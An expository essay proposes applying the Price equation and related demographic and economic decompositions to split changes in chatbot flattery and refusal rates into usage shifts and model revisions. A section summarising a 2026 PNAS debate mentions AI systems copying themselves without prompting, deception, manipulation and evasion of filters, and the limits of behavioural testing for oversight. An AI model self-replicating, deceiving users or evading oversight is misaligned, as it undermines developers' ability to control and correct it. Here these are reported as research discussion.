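# Measuring how much change in AI behaviour comes from shifts in usage and how much from model revisions

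## Two ways the behaviour of deployed AI can change

The average behaviour of the AI models people use changes from year to year. Chatbots may become less flattering, refuse fewer requests, or favour different words. Users can cause such a change by moving to a family of models that behaves differently, and developers can cause one by revising the models within a family. Biologists who study populations and economists who study industries also have to tell these two sources of change apart, and both have formulas that split a change in an average into a part from each source. The best known in biology is the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970.

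In a hypothetical example, half of all chatbot use goes to model family A, which flatters the user on 60% of test prompts, and half goes to family B, which does so on 20%. The average across all use is 40%. A year later it has fallen to 30%. Users may have moved from A to B, leaving A with a quarter of all use. Or usage may have stayed the same while A's developer released a revision that flatters on 40% of prompts. Both changes produce the same average, so nobody could tell from the average alone which one happened.

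| | A's share of use | A flatters on | B's share of use | B flatters on | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50% | 60% | 50% | 20% | 40% |
| Users leave A for B | 25% | 60% | 75% | 20% | 30% |
| A's developer revises it | 50% | 40% | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Both developers cut flattery, users move to A | 75% | 50% | 25% | 10% | 40% |

In the bottom row, both developers have cut flattery by ten points, but users on average encounter as much of it as before because many of them moved to the more flattering model family. Someone who tested only the models would report a drop in flattery that users as a whole did not experience.

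The source of a change also matters to anyone who wants to act on it. If average flattery fell because people left A, those who stayed get as much flattery as before, and a regulator would be wrong to credit A's developer. If the developer revised A, all its users get the new behaviour, including those who preferred the old one, and the developer can undo the change in the next release.

Seven terms generalise the example. A *trait* is a measurable behaviour of a model, such as the share of test prompts on which it flatters the user or refuses. A *version* is one released or served state of a model, with fixed weights (the numbers set during training) and fixed settings. A *lineage* is a series of versions that the analyst treats as successive members of one model family. The *usage share* of a lineage is the fraction of all counted use that goes to it in one period, measured in users, requests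 or tokens (the fragments of text that models process). The *usage-weighted mean* is the average of the trait over lineages, weighted by usage share, as shown in the last column of the table. The *sorting term* is the part of a change in that mean that comes from shifts in usage share between lineages, and the *within-lineage term* is the part that comes from changes in the trait inside lineages.

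Both kinds of change are plausible for real chatbots. In the online discussions of ChatGPT covered by *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), about 10% expressed positive feelings about sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement) or related behaviour, while about 1.3% reported that it had damaged their trust. Posts are weak evidence that anyone switched chatbots, but they suggest users could move toward or away from sycophantic ones. Change within a model family is easier to document. *When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic* (2026) cites a finding that early GPT models strongly preferred the word "delve" and that this preference weakened markedly across later versions.

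Trait scores over time can show whether the available models have changed, but usage shares are also needed to measure change in the behaviour people encounter. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) includes ratings of how flattering different models were in their replies to 60 opening messages, and found no substantial trend toward greater sycophancy over time. The flattery people received could still have risen or fallen, depending on which of those models they chose.

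### Variational and transformational change

The geneticist Richard Lewontin made the same distinction for theories of historical change. Levins and Lewontin (1983), in *The Organism as the Subject and Object of Evolution*, call a theory transformational if it explains change in a collection by a change that every member undergoes. Their modern example is the evolution of the universe, which consists of the histories of individual stars. Each star enters the main sequence, becomes a red giant, then a white dwarf, and finally burns out. Lamarck's account of the giraffe is also transformational, because in it every giraffe stretches its own neck.

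Darwin's theory is variational. The members of the collection differ from the start, and the collection changes because some types persist while others disappear, even if no member changes. A population of giraffes can become taller this way without any giraffe growing a longer neck than it otherwise would have.

Users who leave A for B produce variational change, and a revision of A is transformational change, though the fit is imperfect. In the theories Levins and Lewontin had in mind, the forces of transformation are internal to the thing that changes, the stages come in a fixed order, and the outside world does little more than start the process. A chatbot's revision is instead decided by a team of engineers, perhaps after complaints from users or a rival's success. The distinction therefore applies here only as a way to separate changes in which chatbots people use from changes in the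 chatbots themselves.

How much of a change counts as transformation also depends on which versions the analyst groups together. A version has fixed weights, so strictly speaking its character never changes. An analyst who counted every version as a separate type would find only variational change, as use moved from old versions to new ones. The analyst finds transformation only after linking the versions into a lineage and treating the new one as a revision of the old one.

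Levins and Lewontin also held that, as far as anyone knew, no historical process other than the evolution of living organisms was variational. That seems too strong. By their own definition, a market in which customers switch between unlike products is variational. Darwin himself already saw that natural selection could apply to languages and cultural artefacts, as the philosophers Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine?*

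### Sorting and selection

Users leaving a flattering model family does not by itself show selection against flattery. The palaeontologists Vrba and Gould (1986), in *The hierarchical expansion of sorting and selection*, warned biologists against inferring selection from sorting. Sorting means that some entities in a population multiply and others die out, whatever the cause. Selection is one causal process that can produce it. Sorting among species, for instance, may result from selection on the species themselves, or it may be a by-product of what happens to the organisms inside them. Lloyd and Gould (1993), in *Species selection on variability*, add chance to the list of causes.

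The volutes, a family of sea snails, show that people can describe a trend and still disagree about its cause. Species with narrow ecological requirements took over the group, and species with broad tolerances died out. The specialists went extinct more often, but they also split into new species much more often. Gould had read this as selection among species. A critic could answer that the cause lay in individual organisms, because specialists tend to brood their young, so their populations become isolated and split, whereas drifting larvae keep the populations of other species mixed. Lloyd and Gould defended the species-level reading with a new argument, proposing that the genetic variability of the whole lineage contributed to its survival. A more exact count of snail species would not have ended the dispute, because it was about the cause of the trend.

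The same mistake is possible with chatbots. Family A may lose users because it flatters them, or because its price went up, a phone maker changed the default assistant, or a few large employers signed contracts with B's developer. In all these cases the usage-weighted mean of flattery falls and the sorting term is negative, but users have selected against flattery only in the first. For selection on a trait, Lloyd and Gould require that an entity interact with its environment *through* the trait and that its success depend at least partly on that interaction. For a chatbot, this means that some users would have chosen differently if it had flattered them less, and establishing that requires a test of causation.

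The biological usage also differs in that Vrba and Gould were writing about births and deaths, whereas a lineage of models can gain or lose share without anyone creating or retiring a version.

### The dispute over evolvable AI

In 2026, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published an exchange about how far humans control the selection of AI systems. In April, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned about "evolvable AI", meaning AI whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish a "breeder" scenario, in which humans set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from an "ecosystem" scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. They expect cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation in the ecosystem scenario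 because experiments with very simple digital organisms have produced all of these.

Müller and his co-authors do not regard breeding as safe either. Farmers bred animals for traits such as coat or milk, which had no bearing on whether humans could control the animals' reproduction. But AI developers breed for cognitive ability, the trait that may erode control according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*. The team also doubts that there is a single breeder. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, and users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which variants spread. The team adds, in a passage that Boudry quotes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, that selection acts at several stages of a system's life. A firm may select for docility, but platforms then select for engagement or for evading filters,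 which can bring back traits the firm removed.

Maarten Boudry answered in July with a PNAS letter, "Domesticated, not feral", which condenses that essay. It builds on his earlier paper with Friederich, which disputed an argument by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks. Hendrycks had relied on Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, the variants differ in their success, and offspring inherit the differences. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet these conditions but call them minimal. They argue that evolution can be more or less Darwinian, and that AI development is a marginal case. Engineers redesign systems in large leaps, with some foresight, and borrow ideas from rival lineages, so lines of descent become tangled. The closest analogy is domestication. Companies, regulators and consumers all press for obedient and helpful systems, to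 the point, Boudry writes, of making them "annoyingly risk-averse and sycophantic".

On Boudry's view, it matters little that many different people do the selecting. Thousands of farmers and dog owners with different tastes produced the old crop varieties and dog breeds, and this was still breeding. Users who prefer engaging chatbots may do harm, but the harm comes from human wishes. Boudry adds that when a model behaves deceptively, its developers retrain it and select against the behaviour in later releases. He agrees that AI systems that reproduced in the wild without supervision would be dangerous, and he supports a ban on releasing them.

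In their *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that breeders of complex AI can judge it only by its outward behaviour, which limits their chances of catching rare catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which current systems copied themselves without explicit prompting. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry concedes the point about outward behaviour, noting that breeders worked that way for millennia, but denies that today's models have any stake in their own spread. He writes that nothing about a deployed model's future propagation depends on how successfully it deceives anyone.

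Part of this is a disagreement about quantities. Müller and colleagues describe developers pushing a trait one way and later selectors pushing it back. For flattery, that would appear as a negative within-lineage term and a positive sorting term, as in the bottom row of the table. Boudry argues that developers retrain unwanted behaviour away, which implies a negative within-lineage term for the traits they try to remove. His account would gain support if that term consistently outweighed any opposing sorting term. His claim about propagation can also be partly checked by using usage as a rough proxy for propagation. If deceptive lineages regularly gained share from honest ones, the claim would need defending, although the gain might have other causes.

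Such a measurement would not settle the rest of the dispute. A large sorting term would show that users moved, but Boudry could still call their choices breeding and his opponents could still call them ecology. A trait score based on test prompts can miss a rare failure, a weakness that Müller and colleagues see in all testing of outward behaviour. Systems that copied themselves to other people's machines would probably not appear in anyone's usage statistics. A lineage also does not reproduce just by gaining users, and its success shapes later models only if a developer builds on what succeeded.

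In a second letter to PNAS, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) argue that regulators cannot use the breeder–ecosystem distinction until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. They would assess a system for autonomous replication, heritable persistence of things like prompts and memories, mechanisms of variation, selection pressures and access to the outside world. Market performance is one of several selection pressures on their list, so a split of usage-weighted behaviour would inform only a small part of the assessment. They also propose that developers keep lineage records, which would help an analyst link versions into lineages for such a split by showing which model descends from which.

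### A proposal assembled from existing parts

Nobody appears to have done the full calculation for deployed AI. Searches of preprints and the wider web up to December 2026 found no study that combines trait scores with usage shares for competing model families and splits the change in the average score between usage shifts and model revisions. The method is a proposal based on arithmetic that biologists and economists already use.

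The nearest published work, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026), applies the Price equation inside the training of a single model. The researchers trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded answers more likely. Each question came with a hint from the user. The researchers varied how often the hint was right, but the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. When hints were right at least half the time, some training runs produced a model that followed almost every wrong hint. The effect stayed near zero when hints were right 10% or 25% of the time, or when there were no hints. The Price equation tracked the change closely, and its estimate, averaged over runs, ended within 0.016 of the directly measured change in every condition.

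Their population, however, consists of pairs of a prompt and a response. A sycophantic response is sycophantic whichever stage of training produced it. Training only changes how likely each response is, so the whole change counts as what they call selection. In a comparison of deployed families, the same change would fall entirely under the within-lineage term, because one developer altered one model. The two analyses would be compatible, but their "selection" terms measure different things.

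Other authors have treated whole AI systems as the units that evolve, so far in theory or in small-scale experiments. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) derives the Price equation for a hypothetical population of AIs, and *From Firms to Computation* (2025) extends it to organisations that mix humans and AI. In *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), Dalla Riva analyses competition between model lineages under explicit assumptions about heredity, variation and selection. The experiments use very small models as test cases, and Dalla Riva says they are not meant to model frontier systems at scale.

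Research on AI adoption has the opposite gap, since it measures real usage but not behaviour. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) examines the use of models with public weights in scientific papers. It groups the papers by whether their authorship had links to China, then splits the change in adoption between 2023 and June 2026 into changes within the groups and changes in the mix of groups. A study of flattery would need similar arithmetic, but applied to behaviour rather than adoption. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) splits the share of use that a model version loses in its first year into losses to newer rivals, losses to the firm's own newer versions, and the effects of price changes. This bears directly on where users go when they leave a version, but not on how differently the model they move to behaves.

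## The Price equation applied to usage shares

The Price equation uses a rule about products to separate the effects of usage shifts from those of model revisions, even when both happen at once, as they usually do.

Suppose a quantity equals b times x, and that b later becomes b′ and x becomes x′. With Δ standing for "later minus earlier", the change in the product is

Δ(bx) = b·Δx + x′·Δb

Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, calls this the product rule for finite differences. It first changes x while holding b at its old value, then changes b with x at its new value. The result is exact for changes of any size.

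A family's contribution to average flattery is also a product: its usage share q times its flattery rate z. Adding up the contributions of all families gives the usage-weighted mean, z̄ = Σ q·z, where Σ means "sum over families". Applying the product rule to each family and adding up gives the Price equation:

Δz̄ = Σ Δq·z + Σ q′·Δz

The sorting term, Σ Δq·z, measures the effect of changes in the shares, with every family kept at its initial flattery rate. The within-lineage term, Σ q′·Δz, measures the effect of changes in the flattery rates, with the shares held at their final values.

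Biologists usually call the sorting term "selection" and the other one "transmission". In *Price's equation made clear*, Gardner (2020) uses "transmission" to cover everything except changes in frequency. For chatbots, that would include retraining, a new system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), and a flaw in the second round of testing that lowered every score.

Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, defines q′ as the fraction of the later population that derives from type i in the earlier one, however its members have changed since. So q′ for family B is the share of use that goes to B's later version, and z′ is that version's flattery rate. Even if a revision made B flatter users as often as A used to, B's users would still count under B.

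The equation also holds if the analyst links the two periods by user instead of by family, treating each person as a type whose z is the flattery rate of the chatbot that person uses. If each person made as many requests in the second period as in the first, the "selection" term would be zero and the "transmission" term would include the whole change, even the part due to people switching chatbots.

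### An example with three families

In a hypothetical market of three families, A loses users to B while both developers cut flattery. C stays as it was.

| Family | Share, before → after | Flattery rate, before → after | Δq·z | q′·Δz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 → 0.30 | 0.40 → 0.35 | −0.080 | −0.015 |
| B | 0.30 → 0.50 | 0.60 → 0.45 | +0.120 | −0.075 |
| C | 0.20 → 0.20 | 0.20 → 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
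| Total or mean | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.42 → 0.37 | +0.040 | −0.090 |

The initial mean is 0.50 × 0.40 + 0.30 × 0.60 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.42. The final mean is 0.30 × 0.35 + 0.50 × 0.45 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.37. Average flattery has fallen by five percentage points, but the two terms have opposite signs. Users moved toward the most flattering family, which would have raised the mean to 0.46 at the old flattery rates, and the revisions lowered it by nine points from there.

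The totals are meaningful, but the individual entries under Δq·z are easy to misread. Moving use away from A slightly raised average flattery, despite A's entry of −0.080, because A's initial rate of 0.40 was below the initial mean of 0.42. Measuring each rate from that mean changes A's entry to −0.20 × (0.40 − 0.42) = +0.004 and B's to 0.20 × (0.60 − 0.42) = +0.036. The total is still +0.040 because the changes in share add up to zero.

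### The covariance form

George Price wrote his equation with a covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. To get there, let w = q′/q, the factor by which a family's share grows. It is 0.6 for A, about 1.67 for B and 1 for C. Biologists call w relative fitness. Here it is only relative growth in use, with no suggestion that the family deserved it. (A family with no users in the first period has no w, a problem that the next section takes up.)

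Since q′ = q·w, the change in share Δq equals q·(w − 1). The sorting term becomes Σ q·(w − 1)·z, which is the mean of w·z minus the mean of z. Because the final shares add up to one, the mean of w is also one, and so this difference is the covariance of w and z. The within-lineage term becomes Σ q·w·Δz, the mean of w·Δz. With E for a mean, the equation reads

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w·Δz)

Every mean in the equation uses the initial shares as weights. In the example, the mean of w·z is 0.46, and subtracting 0.42 gives a covariance of +0.04. The mean of w·Δz is −0.09.

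Growth in the whole market does not affect w. Suppose total use triples, from 100 million requests a day to 300 million. Family A grows from 50 million to 90 million, but its w is still 0.6 because the others grew faster. An analyst who starts from the raw growth factors, which are 1.8, 5 and 3, must divide both terms of the equation by the mean growth factor, which is 3. Many published versions of the equation include this division.

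A spreadsheet's covariance function will usually give the wrong value for the sorting term because it weights all families equally. For these three families, it returns 0.044, or 0.067 with the standard sample correction, instead of 0.040. Frank warns against reading the covariance as a summary statistic of a probability distribution. In this equation, it is another way to write Σ Δq·z.

The sorting term is a covariance, so it equals the slope of the regression of w on z multiplied by the variance of z. Here, the variance of the initial flattery rates is 0.0196 and the slope is about 2.04, so a family that flattered ten percentage points more often had a growth factor about 0.2 higher. If all families flattered equally often, the variance and the sorting term would both be zero, even if every user switched families. The revisions brought the families' flattery rates closer together, and the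 variance at the end of the period is 0.0091. With the same slope, the sorting term in the next period would be only about +0.02.

The equation does not predict whether the slope will stay the same. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* notes of changes in songs that both sides of the equation consist of quantities the researcher could already calculate, and that the covariance may be different in the next cultural generation. Nowak and Highfield, whom Frank quotes, go further and compare the equation to a mirage that fools people into thinking they have a model. Frank agrees that it is a mathematical tautology, but replies that the analysis of variance is one too, since it only rewrites a total variance as a sum of parts. He argues that such a rewriting is worth having if it reveals hidden relations. In the example, the equation reveals a move toward flattery that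 the falling average conceals.

### Order and the interaction term

The derivation moved the shares first and the flattery rates second. The opposite order is equally valid, and gives

Δz̄ = Σ Δq·z′ + Σ q·Δz

For the three families, the sorting term is now −0.20 × 0.35 + 0.20 × 0.45 = +0.02, and the within-lineage term is 0.50 × (−0.05) + 0.30 × (−0.15) = −0.07. The two terms still add up to −0.05.

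The two versions differ by the interaction term, Σ Δq·Δz. For A this is (−0.20) × (−0.05) = +0.01, and for B it is 0.20 × (−0.15) = −0.03, for a total of −0.02. The total is negative because B, the family that gained users, also cut its flattery rate the most. The standard Price equation counts the term as within-lineage change, and the reversed version counts it as sorting. A third formula reports it separately. A fourth splits it equally between sorting and within-lineage change by multiplying each change in share by the average of the old and new flattery rates, and each change in rate by the average of the old and new shares.

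| Version | Sorting | Within-lineage | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial traits, final shares (standard) | +0.04 | −0.09 | inside within-lineage |
| Final traits, initial shares | +0.02 | −0.07 | inside sorting |
| Initial traits, initial shares | +0.04 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Midpoints of both | +0.03 | −0.08 | half in each |

All four versions agree here on the direction of each movement, but they don't always. If B had cut its flattery rate to 0.30 instead of 0.45, the sorting term would be +0.04 at the old rates and −0.01 at the new ones, so one analyst would report that users moved toward flattery and another that they moved away from it. *Population ageing and mortality during 1990–2017* describes the same problem in the study of deaths, where most methods are sensitive to the order and the reference group and can give conflicting results from the same data.

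The standard version weights the change from each revision by the model family's final share of use. Frank and Godsoe (2020), in *The generalized Price equation*, justify this choice on the grounds that the consequences of changed measurements depend on the frequencies in the altered population. Suppose a family falls from 50% of use to 1%, and its flattery rate doubles from 40% to 80%. With final shares, the revision adds 0.4 points to the within-lineage term. With initial shares, it adds 20 points, even though very few people encounter the new behaviour.

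The within-lineage term in the reversed version does not depend on where users went, so this version suits someone who wants to judge developers by how they changed the product their existing users had, regardless of its later popularity. The philosopher Samir Okasha strongly favours it in biology for the equivalent reason, that it keeps everything to do with fitness in one term. *A generalised approach to the study and understanding of adaptive evolution* also writes the equation this way. Frank sees benefits and drawbacks in both versions and would keep both.

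Reporting the interaction separately avoids the choice but leaves −0.02 of the change assigned to neither users nor developers. The U.S. Census Bureau, in its manual *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates*, prefers a split into main effects alone because it is simpler to interpret. Midpoint weights provide such a split and treat the two periods alike. Swapping the periods changes only the sign of the midpoint terms, whereas the standard sorting term goes from +0.04 to −0.02.

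Another way to choose between the versions is by timing. The standard version follows the order of events if all the users moved before the developers released their revisions, and the reversed version does if the revisions came first. Midpoint weights are exactly right if shares and flattery rates moved together in a straight line over the period. Demographers have a general method for gradual change, which adds up the effect of each factor along its path. *Evaluation of age-specific causes of death* applies it to Italian life expectancy from 1960 to 2015. Death rates drift from year to year, but a chatbot's behaviour can jump on the day of a release, so the assumption of gradual change fits usage shares better than traits.

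More frequent data make the choice of weights matter less. Suppose the usage shift in the example was spread over a year, both revisions came out in the same month, and a tenth of the shift happened in that month. An analyst who applied the equation month by month would find an interaction term of −0.002 in that month and zero in all the others. As the intervals shrink towards continuous change, the interaction term disappears. Vaupel and Canudas-Romo, in *Decomposing demographic change into direct vs. compositional components*, prove a formula for the continuous case that separates direct change from change in composition. For an analyst with only two snapshots a year apart, midpoint weights seem the safest default, with the interaction term reported alongside so readers can work out the other versions.

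The number of flattering replies is the product of total use, usage share and flattery rate, so splitting up a change in it involves more interactions than splitting up a change in the overall rate. If total use triples as above, flattering replies rise from 42 million to 111 million a day even though the rate falls. The formulas in *Population ageing and mortality* split the number of deaths into three main effects and four interactions. Applied to the 69 million additional flattering replies, they give +84 million for growth, +4 million for sorting, −7 million for revisions and −12 million for the interactions together. The Price equation for the mean leaves out growth, so it describes changes in the typical reply but not in the total amount of flattery.

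### The same algebra in demography and economics

Price thought of his equation mainly as a tool for theory "rather than for numerical calculation". Demographers were already doing such calculations. In 1955, Evelyn Kitagawa published a method for comparing two death rates. One population may have a higher death rate because people of each age are more likely to die, or only because more of its people are old. Her method divides the difference between the rates into a part due to age-specific death rates and a part due to age composition. In the chatbot case, families correspond to age groups, usage shares to age composition, and flattery rates to age-specific death rates.

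Economists arrived at a similar split in 1973, when Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder each published a study of wage gaps. The Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition first uses a regression for each group of workers to estimate how much wages rise with characteristics such as education. It then divides the wage gap into a part due to differences in the groups' characteristics and a part due to differences in what workers with the same characteristics earn. The second part may reflect discrimination.

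Frank shows that the Price equation, Kitagawa's method and the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition all have the form of the product rule. He adds a decomposition from thermodynamics, in which probabilities take the place of shares. Researchers in these fields focus on different terms. The geneticist Ronald Fisher wanted to isolate natural selection and treated the rest as changed context. Economists often care most about the part that may contain discrimination, and demographers use both parts. Frank stresses that the split is purely algebraic. Causal claims need further assumptions, which a later section examines.

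The methods differ in some details. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, point out that Kitagawa's two-part formula uses midpoint weights, and that she also had a three-part version with an interaction term. They find that her method matches the more general Oaxaca-Blinder method only when the outcome is yes or no, the explanatory variables are categories, and the regression is an ordinary linear one. This is compatible with Frank's argument, which concerns the algebra the methods share, although he describes Kitagawa's split using final weights instead of her midpoint weights.

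The chatbot example satisfies these conditions, because a reply either flatters or does not and each reply comes from one family. Oaxaca and Sierminska also mention that Kitagawa's method needs only the proportions in each group, not records of individuals. An AI company could therefore publish its usage shares and flattery rates without releasing anyone's conversations.

Reporting the two terms as percentages of the total change can mislead when they have opposite signs. *Eleven-Year Trends in Stillbirth, Neonatal and Infant Mortality and Birthweight-Specific Risk* applies Kitagawa's method to a maternity centre in Kazakhstan, where combined mortality fell by 7.56 per 1,000 between 2015 and 2025. Lower mortality among babies of similar weight contributed −8.01, and a less favourable mix of birthweights contributed +0.45. The researchers had earlier stated that about 95% of the improvement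 came from the change within weight groups, but they withdrew this because they had compared the absolute sizes of two terms with opposite signs without defining the calculation. In the flattery example, the same method would attribute 69% of the decline to developers, while dividing by the net change would attribute 180% to them. Reporting the terms themselves, −0.09 and +0.04, avoids the problem.

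The Kazakh researchers also repeated the calculation with several years pooled at each end. The contribution of the birthweight mix changed from +0.45 to −0.91, so even its sign depended on the years they compared. A small sorting term calculated from two single months of chatbot use is suspect for the same reason.

### Models within families

Family B's fall from 0.60 to 0.45 may itself combine model revisions with shifts in usage. Suppose B contains a large model that flatters on 80% of prompts and a small one that flatters on 40%, each handling half of B's requests. By the second period, the small model handles three quarters of them, and the developer has cut both flattery rates by five percentage points.

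The Price equation applies to B as if it were a market of its own. The shift from the large model to the small one contributes −0.25 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.40 = −0.10, and the revisions contribute −0.05, which together make up B's fall of 0.15. To carry these figures over to the whole market, the analyst multiplies them by B's final share of 0.50. If s is a model's share of its family's use and y its flattery rate, the full equation is

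Δz̄ = Σ Δq·z + Σ q′·(Σ Δs·y + Σ s′·Δy)

where the sums inside the brackets run over the models in one family.

| Source of change | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Use shifts between families | +0.040 |
| Use shifts between models inside B | −0.050 |
| Developers revise the models (B: −0.025, A: −0.015) | −0.040 |
| Total | −0.050 |

More than half of the within-lineage term of −0.09 came from a shift to a less flattering model that B already offered. The two kinds of usage shift sum to −0.01, so usage moved very slightly toward less flattering models overall, even though it moved toward the more flattering family. The figures do not show whether users picked the small model or B's developer made it the default.

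The expansion can continue to further levels, such as versions within models or families within companies. Mann (2025), in *The Price Equation Since Price*, notes that levels can be added above or below the existing ones. Grouping families into companies splits the sorting term into shifts between companies and shifts between families within a company. Dividing a family into smaller units splits the within-lineage term. Every unit must belong to exactly one group, and its successor must stay in the corresponding group, so a model that its developer moved from one family to another would need special treatment.

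Price and the biologist W. D. Hamilton developed this recursion to study selection among groups of organisms, but Frank points out that the arithmetic works even if the groups have no biological meaning. In *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025), he applies the same expansion to populations of parameter vectors and describes the result as still true by notation alone. Adding levels therefore gives a finer description without adding assumptions, but it requires usage data for each level.

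### Beyond the average

An average can hide how unequal users' experiences are. The standard deviation of the flattery rates across all use is one measure of this inequality, but the original Price equation does not cover it because a standard deviation is not a simple weighted mean. Frank and Godsoe extend the method to any statistic that depends on shares and traits. The analyst calculates the statistic with the old shares and traits, then with the new shares and old traits, and finally with the new shares and traits. For the three families, the standard deviation goes from 14.0 points to 15.6 and then to 9.5. The shifts in use made users' experiences slightly more unequal, and the revisions made them much more alike.

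Some traits have no natural numerical scale. Mann imagines a shop with equal numbers of red, green and blue balls and a child who takes only the red ones. The child has selected for colour, but the "average colour" rises, falls or stays the same depending on which number stands for which colour. Mann therefore represents each ball by a list with a 1 in the place of its colour and 0 elsewhere, so that the usual algebra tracks the whole distribution of colours. In the order red, green, blue, the child's choice contributes (+2/3, −1/3, −1/3) to the change in that distribution. If half of the chosen balls then turned green, this would contribute a further (−1/2, +1/2, 0).

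The same method can describe how chatbots respond to borderline requests, where a reply may be a full answer, a partial answer or a refusal. Suppose family A always gives a partial answer, while family B gives a full answer half the time and refuses the other half. If a fifth of all use moves from A to B, the sorting term for full answers, partial answers and refusals is (+0.10, −0.20, +0.10). A compliance score that gave a refusal 0, a partial answer 0.5 and a full answer 1 would stay the same, because both families average 0.5, even though users now get more full answers and more refusals. If B then had half of all use and replaced half of its refusals with partial answers, the within-lineage term would be (0, +0.125, −0.125). The entries in each term add up to zero because every reply that leaves one category enters another.

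Mann concedes that the categorical equation only slightly modifies an older technique, which applies the ordinary Price equation to each category separately. Both produce the same numbers, so an analyst who already has a spreadsheet for flattery could run it three times, once for each kind of reply.

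## Accounting for new and retired models

So far the example market has had the same three families at the start and end of the period. Suppose in the next period C's developer retires it, and another company launches family D, which gains 30% of all use.

| Family | Share, before → after | Flattery rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 → 0.30 | 0.35 → 0.30 |
| B | 0.50 → 0.40 | 0.45 → 0.40 |
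| C | 0.20 → 0 | 0.20 → none |
| D | 0 → 0.30 | none → 0.50 |
| Total or mean | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.37 → 0.40 |

Average flattery rises by three percentage points, even though the rates for A and B both fall by five. The two-term Price equation cannot divide this rise into sorting and within-lineage change, because D is new. Its growth factor w would be 0.30 divided by zero, and it has no initial flattery rate to put into the formula.

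C is easier to handle. It has no final flattery rate, but the standard version of the equation multiplies C's change in flattery by its final share, which is zero, so the missing rate doesn't affect the result. Mann treats apples that a shopper leaves behind at the grocer's the same way, keeping them in the calculation with a share of zero. The version with final traits and initial shares works for D but requires a final rate for C. Midpoint weights require both D's initial rate and C's final rate.

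Guessing the missing rate does not help, because the split between the sorting and within-lineage terms depends on the guess. D adds 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15 to the final mean in every case. Assuming that D would have flattered on 50% of prompts in the earlier period gives a sorting term of +0.065 and a within-lineage term of −0.035. Assuming 20% gives −0.025 and +0.055.

Biologists know this limit. In *Foundations of Ecological and Evolutionary Change*, Duthie and Luque (2025) describe the Price equation as complete and exact for any closed population. Newborn animals fit in because they have parents in the earlier population, but D is more like an immigrant, which has no parents there.

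### A third term for newcomers

In *Generalization of the Price Equation for Evolutionary Change*, Kerr and Godfrey-Smith (2009) derived an equation that allows any pattern of links between ancestors and descendants. It covers migration and includes the Price equation as a special case. As Frank explains, their method records how many connections each ancestor has with each descendant. Some descendants may have none, such as immigrants or, in studies of culture, newly invented ideas.

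Their notation is complex, so Frank gives a simpler version. Let p be the fraction of the later population that has no ancestors, and z̄* the average trait in that fraction. The final mean is then p·z̄* plus (1 − p) times the average of everyone else. Subtracting the initial mean z̄ from both parts gives

Δz̄ = (1 − p)·[Cov(w, z) + E(w·Δz)] + p·(z̄* − z̄)

The square brackets contain the ordinary Price equation for the families that have ancestors, with their final shares rescaled to add up to one. In the example, p is 0.30, and A and B have 3/7 and 4/7 of the remaining use. The covariance is +0.037 and the mean of w·Δz is −0.050. Multiplying both by 0.70 gives +0.026 for sorting and −0.035 for within-lineage change. D's term is 0.30 × (0.50 − 0.37) = +0.039, and the three terms add up to the rise of 0.03.

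In *A mathematical description of fossilization*, Loron (2024) derives the same three-term equation for fossils. In one example, a community of three soft-bodied worms with a hardness score of 1 and two trilobites with a score of 2 has an average hardness of 1.4. The later fossil bed contains both trilobites, one worm that has mineralised to a hardness of 2, and two shell fragments of hardness 3 from elsewhere, so its average is 2.4. Of the 1.0 increase, the loss of the other two worms contributed 0.16, the mineralisation 0.20 and the shells 0.64.

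The covariance term, which Loron calls selective preservation, includes both the lost worms and C's retirement. The sorting term of +0.026 therefore combines the effects of the developer's decision to withdraw C and users' decisions to leave B. Withdrawing C raised the average because C was the least flattering family, while the loss of users from B lowered it because B was the most flattering family in the old market.

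Frank also describes a method by the ecologists Fox and Kerr that treats gains and losses separately. It compares the total functioning of two ecosystems, such as two sites with partly different species. Species found only at the second site are gains and those found only at the first are losses, and each is measured by how far it differs from the average at its own site. Economists had been arguing for years over which benchmark to use.

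### The economists' formulas

Economists who study productivity routinely deal with entry and exit, because factories open and close. Their formulas apply directly to chatbots if model families replace firms or factories, usage shares replace market or employment shares, and flattery rates replace productivity. Economists have since used some of these formulas to study markups and labour's share of income, and a later section reports the results. Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan, in *Aggregate Productivity Growth*, found that the measured contribution of reallocation is somewhat sensitive to subtle differences in the decomposition method.

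Much of the difference comes down to one number. As the previous section did with the initial mean, an analyst can subtract any reference level R from every flattery rate without changing the total:

Δz̄ = Σ [q′·(z′ − R) − q·(z − R)]

A new family contributes q′·(z′ − R), so it raises the average only if its flattery rate z′ is higher than R. A retired family contributes −q·(z − R). The choice of R affects how the change is divided among surviving, new and retired families, but not the total.

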